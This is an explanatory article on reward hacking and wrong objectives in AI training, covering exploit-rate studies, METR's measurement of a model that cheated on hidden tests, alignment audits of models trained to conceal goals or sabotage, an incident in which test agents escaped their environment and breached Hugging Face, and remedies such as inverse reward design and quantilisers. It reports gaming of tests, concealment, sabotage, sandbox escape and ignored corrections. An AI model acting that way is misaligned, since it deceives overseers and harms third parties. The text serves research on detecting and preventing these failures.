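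Thaman's results are fairly encouraging for predicting *which* models will hack. The ranking of the 13 models hardly changed between standard and hard tasks. Their exploit rates did change, though, and a model with a rate of zero on standard tasks could still exploit hard ones. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates rose sharply at the fifth step, so a test that stopped at four would have missed the rise. The fifth step was the first that a grader judged by criteria the agent couldn't check for itself.

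Scale can also change whether a remedy works. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a method that trains models to behave more consistently, using models with deliberately planted faults. At 7 to 20 billion parameters, the method reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion, it reduced reward hacking in no runs and increased it by 23% on average. In all of those same 70-billion runs, the method reduced another planted fault, a broad tendency towards misaligned answers, so a developer could not assume that the trend for one fault would hold for the other.

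Improving the reward can matter as much as using a larger model. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on images and text. Hacking became less common as the models grew, but a reward based only on the final answer favoured the wrong behaviour at every size. With an improved reward, the largest model still hacked 11.9% of the time.

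### Predicting the start of hacking

Within a single training run, the training reward is a poor warning sign. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the answers that an automatic checker accepts into correct ones and hacks, and the reward depends only on their total. Suppose correct answers rise from 40% to 45% of all answers while hacks rise from 5% to 15%. The reward increases from 0.45 to 0.60, but hacks now make up a quarter of the accepted answers instead of a ninth. If hacks then displace correct answers, the reward can keep rising while correctness falls.

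Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier sign of hacking. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass such a test without solving the task. Their score is the share of programs for which the model's answers clearly cover all three points. In the main experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, this score passed 35% near step 124, while the hacking rate reached a sustained 25% near step 164.

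The score helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, while those that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. The score also stayed high when the researchers switched a model that was already hacking to the correct reward, even though its hacking rate dropped from 40% to 3%. When they restored the faulty reward, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model that has stopped hacking may therefore start again much sooner than a new one would.

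This forecasts a known kind of failure. The researchers built the test set from programs that passed the faulty tests and failed the complete ones, so they needed the true reward to construct it. The score also doesn't directly predict how often a model hacks. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 had the highest score, 82%, but hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models.

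*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) starts from the fact that a policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it and the judge then rewards it. A model that produces an exploit once in a million answers has about a 10% chance of producing it at all in a training run of 100,000 answers. At a rate of one in 10,000, it will almost certainly produce it several times. A modest difference in how often two models produce an exploit before training can therefore determine whether it appears during training.

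Task difficulty affects how strongly training reinforces an exploit. A common algorithm weights each answer in a group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 12 of 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, each success gets a weight of about 0.6. If an exploit is the only success among 16, its weight is about 3.9. This could explain part of the link between hard tasks and hacking.

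Auditing a verifier alone can mislead developers about whether a policy will exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found* cites an earlier experiment in which a small verifier failed fixed tests at a high rate, but the trained policy did not exploit it. The policy did exploit a more accurate verifier that developers had fine-tuned from the same model.

The timing also depends on the kind of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied judges with known biases. Models tended to exploit biases towards a certain tone or wording early in training and a bias towards self-praise later. The paper links these differences to how closely each bias is tied to the task.

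*SimHack* (2026) learns how hacking develops in reference runs and uses this to simulate a new run before training starts. Its forecasts captured how the onset of hacking shifts with model size, learning rate, number of answers per prompt and prompt order. The paper recommends the method for estimating the onset and comparing the risk of different training plans, but not for reproducing a run in detail. Still, the transfer across model sizes is direct evidence that smaller runs can help predict hacking in larger ones.

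*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence for rewards based on written checklists. A weak verifier graded medical answers from models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Exploitation, measured as the share of newly credited checklist items that a stronger panel of judges rejected, grew at a comparable rate for all three models. But the best point to stop training could not be predicted from one size to another, since it came at step 250 for the smallest model, step 200 for the middle one and step 400 for the largest.

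### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

Predicting the failures of stronger agents from weaker ones requires a measure of strength, which reward hacking can also distort. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In some tasks, Sol submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in one it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

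| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting a cheat as a success scores the model by Û, the result of the task's own tests. METR usually counts it as a failure, which is closer to U. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 by that measure. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. Discarding the cheats doesn't resolve this difference, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

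METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A fall in detected cheating across models would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better, and a developer would need to know which before extrapolating the trend. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate of detected cheating, and that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

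### Which errors extrapolate

Prediction works best when weaker agents already exploit the error to some extent. This is often true of errors in a learned reward model. Even a little optimisation favours some overrated answers, and more optimisation makes them more common, so a developer with enough gold judgements can fit a curve of gold score against optimisation and estimate its peak. Known loopholes in a checker are also fairly predictable if the developer can measure how often the agent tries them and how often the checker accepts them.

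The direction of the error also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared seven faulty verifiers, each with a fault at one stage of the reward calculation, in a setting where the exact reward is known. Training with one that gave too much credit led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repeated run, and the agent exploited a second, differently built optimistic verifier even more. An overall error rate does not capture this, because an agent can exploit a consistent, reproducible mistake more than random ones.

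Trends are least reliable when the reward omits a consideration or substitutes a different concept, and a stronger agent can find a strategy that weaker ones never use. But the type of error is only a rough guide. A misweighted reward that penalised lane changes too little produced a sudden fall, while the penalty for shooting in Riverraid did no harm.

For such errors, a developer can look for the strategy directly instead of extrapolating from scores. In the highway example, anyone who thought of stopping the cars on the ramp could have calculated before training any networks that this would score higher, with an average speed of 20.7 against 20.

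## How well do existing tests find a wrong objective in trained models?

A developer who fails to think of an exploit in advance has to find it by testing the trained model. The quality of a test depends on its hit rate, which is the share of faulty models or outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound ones it flags. Published papers on these tests often report only one of these rates or combine both into a single score.

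### Comparing a policy with one that people trust

Pan and colleagues, whose larger traffic networks learned to stop cars on the ramp, also proposed a 2022 benchmark, Polynomaly, for detecting such changes. It gives a detector a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, and the detector must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. The benchmark has 74 policies from the traffic and epidemic environments. One of the researchers labelled each policy by its true reward and left out unclear cases. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, because these did reasonably well without exploiting the reward.

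The baseline detectors run the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, compare its probabilities for the next action with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They measure the distance between the two distributions with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The anomaly score is either the average or the range of these distances over the run. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50% for guessing.

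| Environment and error | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighted | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60% on at least one error, and no detector is best on every error. In the epidemic simulation, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence does slightly worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger distance does well. This may be because the larger networks differed mainly in when they tightened restrictions, and averaging over a long run makes a brief difference look small.

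The samples are also small. The first row is based on seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so 81% means that the detector put 17 of 21 pairs in the right order. Pan and colleagues also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and the hit rate. The best F1 score at any threshold for the first row is 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

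The need for a trusted policy is a more basic limitation, because distance from that policy shows that another policy is different but not whether it is better or worse. Suppose the mail sorter's trusted policy is r2, which delivers 50 letters in 100 and rejects the rest. Procedure r3 treats 20 letters differently from r2 and gets all 20 wrong. The careful reader delivers the same 50 letters as r2 and another 30, all correctly, so it differs on 30. A detector based on distance would rate the careful reader as more suspicious than r3.

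Someone also has to judge the trusted policy by the true utility before the comparison can start. The comparison is impossible for a task that no trusted system can do. Pan and colleagues also warn that a policy may learn to evade a detector if developers use that detector in training.

### Checking the output

Programming tasks allow a more direct check, because the problem statement defines a correct solution. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems, each in a folder with some test cases and the script that ran them. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the test files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

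Nine of the 154 problems specified the wrong utility, because their tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex cheated on four of these nine by writing the expected answers into its program, but did so on only one of the other 145.

Held-out tests were poor at detecting hacks. According to the results table for the 145 sound problems, nine solutions from three agents passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Two of the nine were hacks, three were shortcuts that worked for many inputs but not all, and four were honest attempts. The held-out tests missed three more hacks. Two of these failed even the visible tests, and in the third the agent edited the test script but submitted a correct program.

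*Countdown-Code* (2026) agrees that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. It calculates the hacking rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests, so that a model too weak to pass any of them doesn't look honest. This makes sense for comparing how readily models cheat, but it leaves out failed attempts to cheat, which also matter when looking for a wrong objective.

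Watching for changes to the test files also produced false alarms. Gemini deleted the test script six times, each time after writing a correct solution. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up after itself.

Language models that read the problem and the solution did better. On 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed no hacks on the sound problems and raised one false alarm. On the problems with faulty tests, it missed two and raised two false alarms, though most of these were borderline. However, only 12 of the 308 solutions were hacks, and a judge that misses 22% of hacks would still have a 5% chance of catching all 12. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only solutions that some detector had flagged, so the count would leave out any hack that every detector missed.

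Judges did much worse on a harder benchmark. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), of the evaluation company Patronus AI, used Claude Opus 4.5 to write realistic coding sessions, which three software engineers checked. The final set has 268 sessions with hacks of 54 kinds and 249 clean ones, some of which look suspicious at first. The researchers report that the best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

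By the paper's own definition, the second figure is an F1 score averaged over the hacked and the clean sessions, although the paper describes it as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 found. On the full set, a judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it found one hack in eight, and 63% if it found about a third. When Claude Opus 4.5 read sessions one at a time, all its flags were correct, but it missed most of the hacks. The judges unanimously flagged 3.5% of the clean sessions, so each judge's false-alarm rate was at least that high.

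The judges were good at recognising mechanical hacks, such as edited tests, but bad at recognising those that depended on what the user wanted. They often excused a hack because the user had accepted the work. A user's acceptance is only a proxy for the true utility, so a judge that relies on it can make the same error it is supposed to find.

### Planting a loophole

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the tester adds a tempting exploit to a task and an automatic check that records whether the agent uses it, so no judge is needed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method from games to 89 coding environments and includes 2,225 recorded runs, 25 per environment.

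If the check works as intended, it catches every use of the planted exploit and raises almost no false alarms. It can't detect any other exploit, because the tester has judged only one kind of behaviour by the true utility in advance. The check is good for measuring how often different models use a known exploit, but a model that doesn't use the planted one may still find another that the tester overlooked.

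### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an *alignment audit*, investigators look for faults in a model without knowing in advance what they are. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a wrong objective in a language model, to exploit errors in reward models, and had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the method and repeat most of it on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

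The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. It then learned to give answers that a reward model with these biases would score highly. For this stage, Marks and colleagues used example answers and reinforcement learning, while the replication used pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, the model learned not to reveal its objective when questioners tried to extract it.

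In both versions, the researchers left five of the biases out of the second stage. The replicated model also exploited these five, although it had only read about them. This suggests that it had inherited the error as an internal goal, a general objective of pleasing reward models, and had not just learned a list of separate habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Two techniques in the original study got around the model's training to conceal it. One made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. The other had the model continue a text that describes "the assistant" in the third person, which revealed something in 11.4%. Even the lower rate is useful, because an auditor who draws 100 samples has a 70% chance of getting at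 least one that reveals something about the biases.

Neither technique worked on the replicated model, which almost never confessed after the final stage. The success of the original techniques therefore depended on details of how the model had learned to conceal its objective.

The replication found a clue in the model's internal activity that was missing from its answers. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One of the 20 most active features was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding decimal places. It was also active on the invented documents about biases, but it responds to chemistry and other technical subjects too. The researchers didn't run a new audit, so they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

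### Auditing at a larger scale

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* uses an AI investigator instead. Each of the benchmark's 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, which include writing test answers into programs and designing reward functions that are easy to exploit. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about what was planted. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

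The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or changed a model's internals helped with some models but did less well than the best tools that used only outputs. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

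The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker concealment training. It was 22.2% for models that had learned it from demonstrations and had stronger concealment training. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

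Finding evidence was often easier than interpreting it. In models that wrote test answers into their programs, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

These success rates don't measure false alarms, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the investigator can make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. The same applies to the 2025 result in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, where an automated agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

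In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

The auditor identified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the two benign models. Clearing two benign models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

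The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote an overall summary. All five models, including the benign ones, generally behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which hid the difference between the saboteurs and the benign models. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result applies only to models that don't try to hide what they are doing.

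### From planted errors to natural ones

*Polynomaly* planted an error in the reward, and training produced the bad behaviour, whereas researchers in the audits mostly trained the behaviour in directly. Only the first design tests whether a detector can find what a model inherits from a wrong utility. The hacks in *EvilGenie* are closer to natural errors because nobody trained the agents to commit them, though the researchers made cheating easy.

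The hit rate on planted behaviours could overstate or understate the rate for natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerges gradually and affects the whole model. But training to resist questioning made the planted behaviours harder to find, and most natural errors come without it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a developer can't take 58% as an estimate of the hit rate on the next real model.

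Some of these lessons should apply to natural faults even if the percentages don't. Averaging over a large set of conversations can obscure rare but clear evidence of a fault, whether or not it was planted. A tool that works on models trained one way may fail on models trained another way, so a developer who doesn't know how a natural error arose should use several tools. A tool that misses a simple planted fault is unlikely to find a subtler natural one of the same kind.

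Even a successful audit may identify only what a model does or aims at. Auditors need more evidence to show that the specified utility is at fault, because a model trained on a correct reward can also learn a wrong goal when its training environments are too narrow.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when its agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

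Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. This resembles the automated audit of the saboteurs, in which the evidence was present but did not reach the final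 judgement.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, claims that the safeguards on the company's released products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own assessment of a case it already knew about, and the report gives no false-alarm rate. However accurate such safeguards are, they can't detect an attack in a test environment where they aren't running.

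Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using to test them. OpenAI then asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes their analysis. METR inferred that the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

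On either account, the agents appear to have pursued a high score by means that OpenAI did not intend. Attributing this to a misspecified training reward is a further inference. A reward that gave credit for passing tests by any means could have taught them to behave this way. But they could also have learned to pursue scores in training environments where cheating was impossible, so the reward didn't need to distinguish cheating from honest work. OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security is consistent with both explanations. To decide between them, investigators would need to know which actions the training reward favoured and whether changing that reward removes the behaviour.

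## Can an agent be built to doubt the utility it is given?

Audits and similar tests are meant to detect a wrong objective after training. A designer can also try to build an agent that never treats the specified utility as final, so that an error in that utility does less harm.

Russell, who co-wrote the definition of bounded optimality, later argued for building agents that doubt the utility they are given. In *AI*, a set of talk slides, he observes that AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory all assume that someone outside the theory supplies the utility function. The definition of bounded optimality makes the same assumption. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he calls it a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed objective in the real world, where people have little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that pursue people's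 objectives without being certain what those objectives are, and that keep learning about them from people's choices, requests and commands.

Uncertainty about the objective makes no difference by itself. As Russell notes, a machine that will never learn anything more can average the possible utility functions and maximise the average, which is itself a fixed objective. Suppose the mail sorter has 8 seconds per letter and does not know the value m of a misrouted letter, which is 1 with probability 60% and −1 otherwise. Procedure r3 is worth 0.7 if m is 1 and 0.3 if m is −1, an average of 0.54, while r2 is worth 0.5 in both cases. A sorter that cannot learn more runs r3, just as it would if m were fixed at 0.2. If it can ask the designer for m first, it runs r3 when m is 1 and r2 when m is −1, for an average of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, a gain of 0.08 per letter.

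Russell's formal version is the *assistance game*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function, and updates it as the human acts. Just as the sorter gains from asking, the robot gains from letting the human switch it off, provided the human does so only when that is the better outcome.

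### Treating the specified utility as evidence

Writing a utility function is also a human action, so the result can be evidence of what the human wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea. In the optimal reward problem, a designer who knows the true utility looks for the best reward to give a limited agent. Inverse reward design instead treats the designer as limited, and the agent infers the reward the designer meant from the one the designer wrote.

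The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to truly good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. Each history has a list of features φ, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses, and a reward function gives each feature a weight. The total reward is w·φ, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, M̃ the environment the designer had in mind, and φ̃ the average features of an agent that optimises w̃ in M̃. A designer whose true weights are w then writes w̃ with probability

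P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β·w·φ̃)

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over all the reward functions the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃.

Suppose the designer was thinking only of grass and dirt, and the robot then encounters lava. In an environment without lava, the lava count is zero under every reward function. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was before.

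The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the direct route to its target takes 6 steps, one of them across lava, and a detour takes 10. Each step costs 1, and the lava square is equally likely to add −10, 0 or 10. The lava costs nothing on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward goes straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights w_i from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case:

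ξ* = argmax over routes ξ of min over i of w_i·φ(ξ)

The direct route scores −16 in the worst case and the detour −10, so the robot takes the detour.

This method would have protected the mail sorter if its designer had a 6-second deadline in mind. No program misroutes a letter in that time, so the designer's choice gives no information about m. If the deadline later rises to 8 seconds, r3 is worth between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on where m falls between −1 and 1. A cautious sorter therefore stays with r2, which is certain to be worth 0.5.

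### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's reward encourages the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava appears only in the test map, where it covers 5% of the area. In the simplest version, the robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava far better than one that took the reward literally.

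In a second version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training. In the test, some squares register as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A reward based on either sensor would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the cautious robot prefers squares that register as a target on both.

The harder versions have no lava indicator. Instead, the robot receives 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. When the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, the cautious robot did about as well as it had with the indicators. When the designer first trained a classifier for the three known terrains and then based the reward on its output, every method did much worse, in part because the classifier could label lava as a target.

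The worst-case rule avoids anything unfamiliar, so the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The rule also needs a baseline for comparing rewards. If the designer measures every reward relative to one action, that action scores zero under all weights, and the robot picks it unless another action is better under all of them. The best baseline in the experiments was the average of the features seen in training, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training map. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to matter more than caution.

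### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A *quantiliser* limits the influence of the specified utility Û without trying to correct it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The designer supplies a trusted distribution D over actions, such as how often a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by Û and draws at random from the top fraction q of D. When q = 1, it imitates D. As q shrinks, it comes closer to maximising Û over the actions that D includes.

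The agent takes any action a with a probability of at most D(a)/q. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·c(a)

where Q(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution, even if the harm is of a kind that nobody thought to measure.

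Suppose the trusted distribution for the mail sorter runs r2 90% of the time and r1 and r3 5% each. A sorter that imitates this distribution misroutes 1 letter in 100 on average, all of them under r3, which misroutes 20 in 100. The top tenth under Û is equal parts r3 and r2, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 runs each half the time and misroutes 10 letters in 100. That is ten times the rate under imitation and half the rate of a sorter that maximises Û. But the quantiliser's true quality is only 0.4, compared with 0.475 for imitation. With q = 0.5, it runs r3 10% of the time and its true quality is 0.48.

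Unlike a penalty on average divergence, the cap limits every action separately. In the example of rare, enormous errors, a policy could raise the chance of an error from one in a million to one in a thousand with almost no penalty. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could raise it only to one in 100,000. Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since it makes any answer at most n times as likely, but this gives little protection at n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried.

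Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) shows when a quantiliser gives the best guarantee. If Û can overrate actions without limit but can underrate them only by a fixed amount, no other strategy has a better worst case. If Û can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a fixed amount, either imitating people or maximising Û has a better worst case than a quantiliser. If Û can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

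Carey also trained quantilisers to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the specified reward was for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this reward fell over. The quantilisers beat the maximisers on true reward in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gives a guarantee only for one of those two, a pinball game, so it did not predict where the method would help.

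MIRI acknowledges in its summary that the method depends heavily on the trusted distribution and that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an agent draws from the top tenth of actions at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

### When the utility leaves something out

A utility function can also fail in familiar situations because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valued attributes that compete for limited resources. The robot's utility function includes only some of these attributes.

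Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero:

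| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Specified utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first improves on its starting point, then leaves people worse off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that rewarding any other pair of attributes also eventually lowers true utility.

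The loss here stops growing when the neglected attributes reach zero. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit: gains in one attribute must eventually require losses in another, those losses must eventually outweigh any gain, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For example, suppose true utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), x + y cannot exceed zero, and the robot maximises x. True utility is −2 when both attributes are zero, about −148 when x is 5 and y is −5, and about −22,000 when x is 10 and y is −10.

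The theorem assumes that the robot eventually maximizes the specified utility. A robot with limited means may stop near the point that is best for its designer, who might then see only the benefits of the incomplete utility until someone upgrades the hardware.

### Revising the utility as the agent works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human can avoid the loss by changing the specified utility at regular intervals. Each time, the human rewards the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity because they are scarce, so rewarding them raises true utility. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the human stops the system at a true utility of 20.

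This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources. Otherwise it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The robot must also not interfere with the revisions or change the world too much between checks. If a faster robot makes the same changes in half the time, the human has to check twice as often.

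The human also has to know which attributes currently matter most. To revise the robot's utility, the human must therefore repeatedly judge by the true utility, but only has to compare small changes from the current state, not write out the whole function. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, the human can do even better, and eventually reach the best possible state, by rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes together at each step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of attributes unchanged.

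### When the model of the human is wrong

An agent that infers the utility needs a model of how people's words and actions relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the agent cannot learn this model from behaviour alone, so the designer has to supply it and may get it wrong.

Suppose the mail sorter's designer had the 8-second deadline in mind and still counted every delivery as a success. The designer could choose m = 1, which leads to r3, or m = −1, which leads to r2. If the sorter starts with equal probabilities for these two values, inverse reward design gives the true value of −1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(0.2β)). This is 12% for β = 10 and about 1 in 22,000 for β = 50. At β = 50, even a cautious sorter that considers a hundred samples from the posterior will almost certainly miss the true value and run r3. Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer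 did not foresee, but it makes the sorter more confident in the designer's mistake when the designer foresaw the situation and misjudged it.

Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the inverse reward design paper, makes a similar distinction in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). She argues that developers who train language models on human feedback should keep a full distribution over reward functions instead of a single best estimate. If people liked answers that happened to contain a few emojis, the distribution would leave open whether the emojis were the reason. But it would not help with feedback that is consistently wrong in one direction. In one of her examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the model hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees only the new reservation and approves.

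Dragan adds that language models now contain a good deal of information about what people want, so a developer might simply ask them. Their answers are unreliable, however. She describes a model that was asked about a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy. It rejected the plan when the prompt asked for an explanation but approved it when the prompt asked only for yes or no.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs a game in which an agent with a faulty model ignores every correction. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which, so its value is either 2 or −50. In one game in ten, a programmer gets a sign wrong and the agent calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which is 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the agent takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about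 θ. It loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No game can be worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give.

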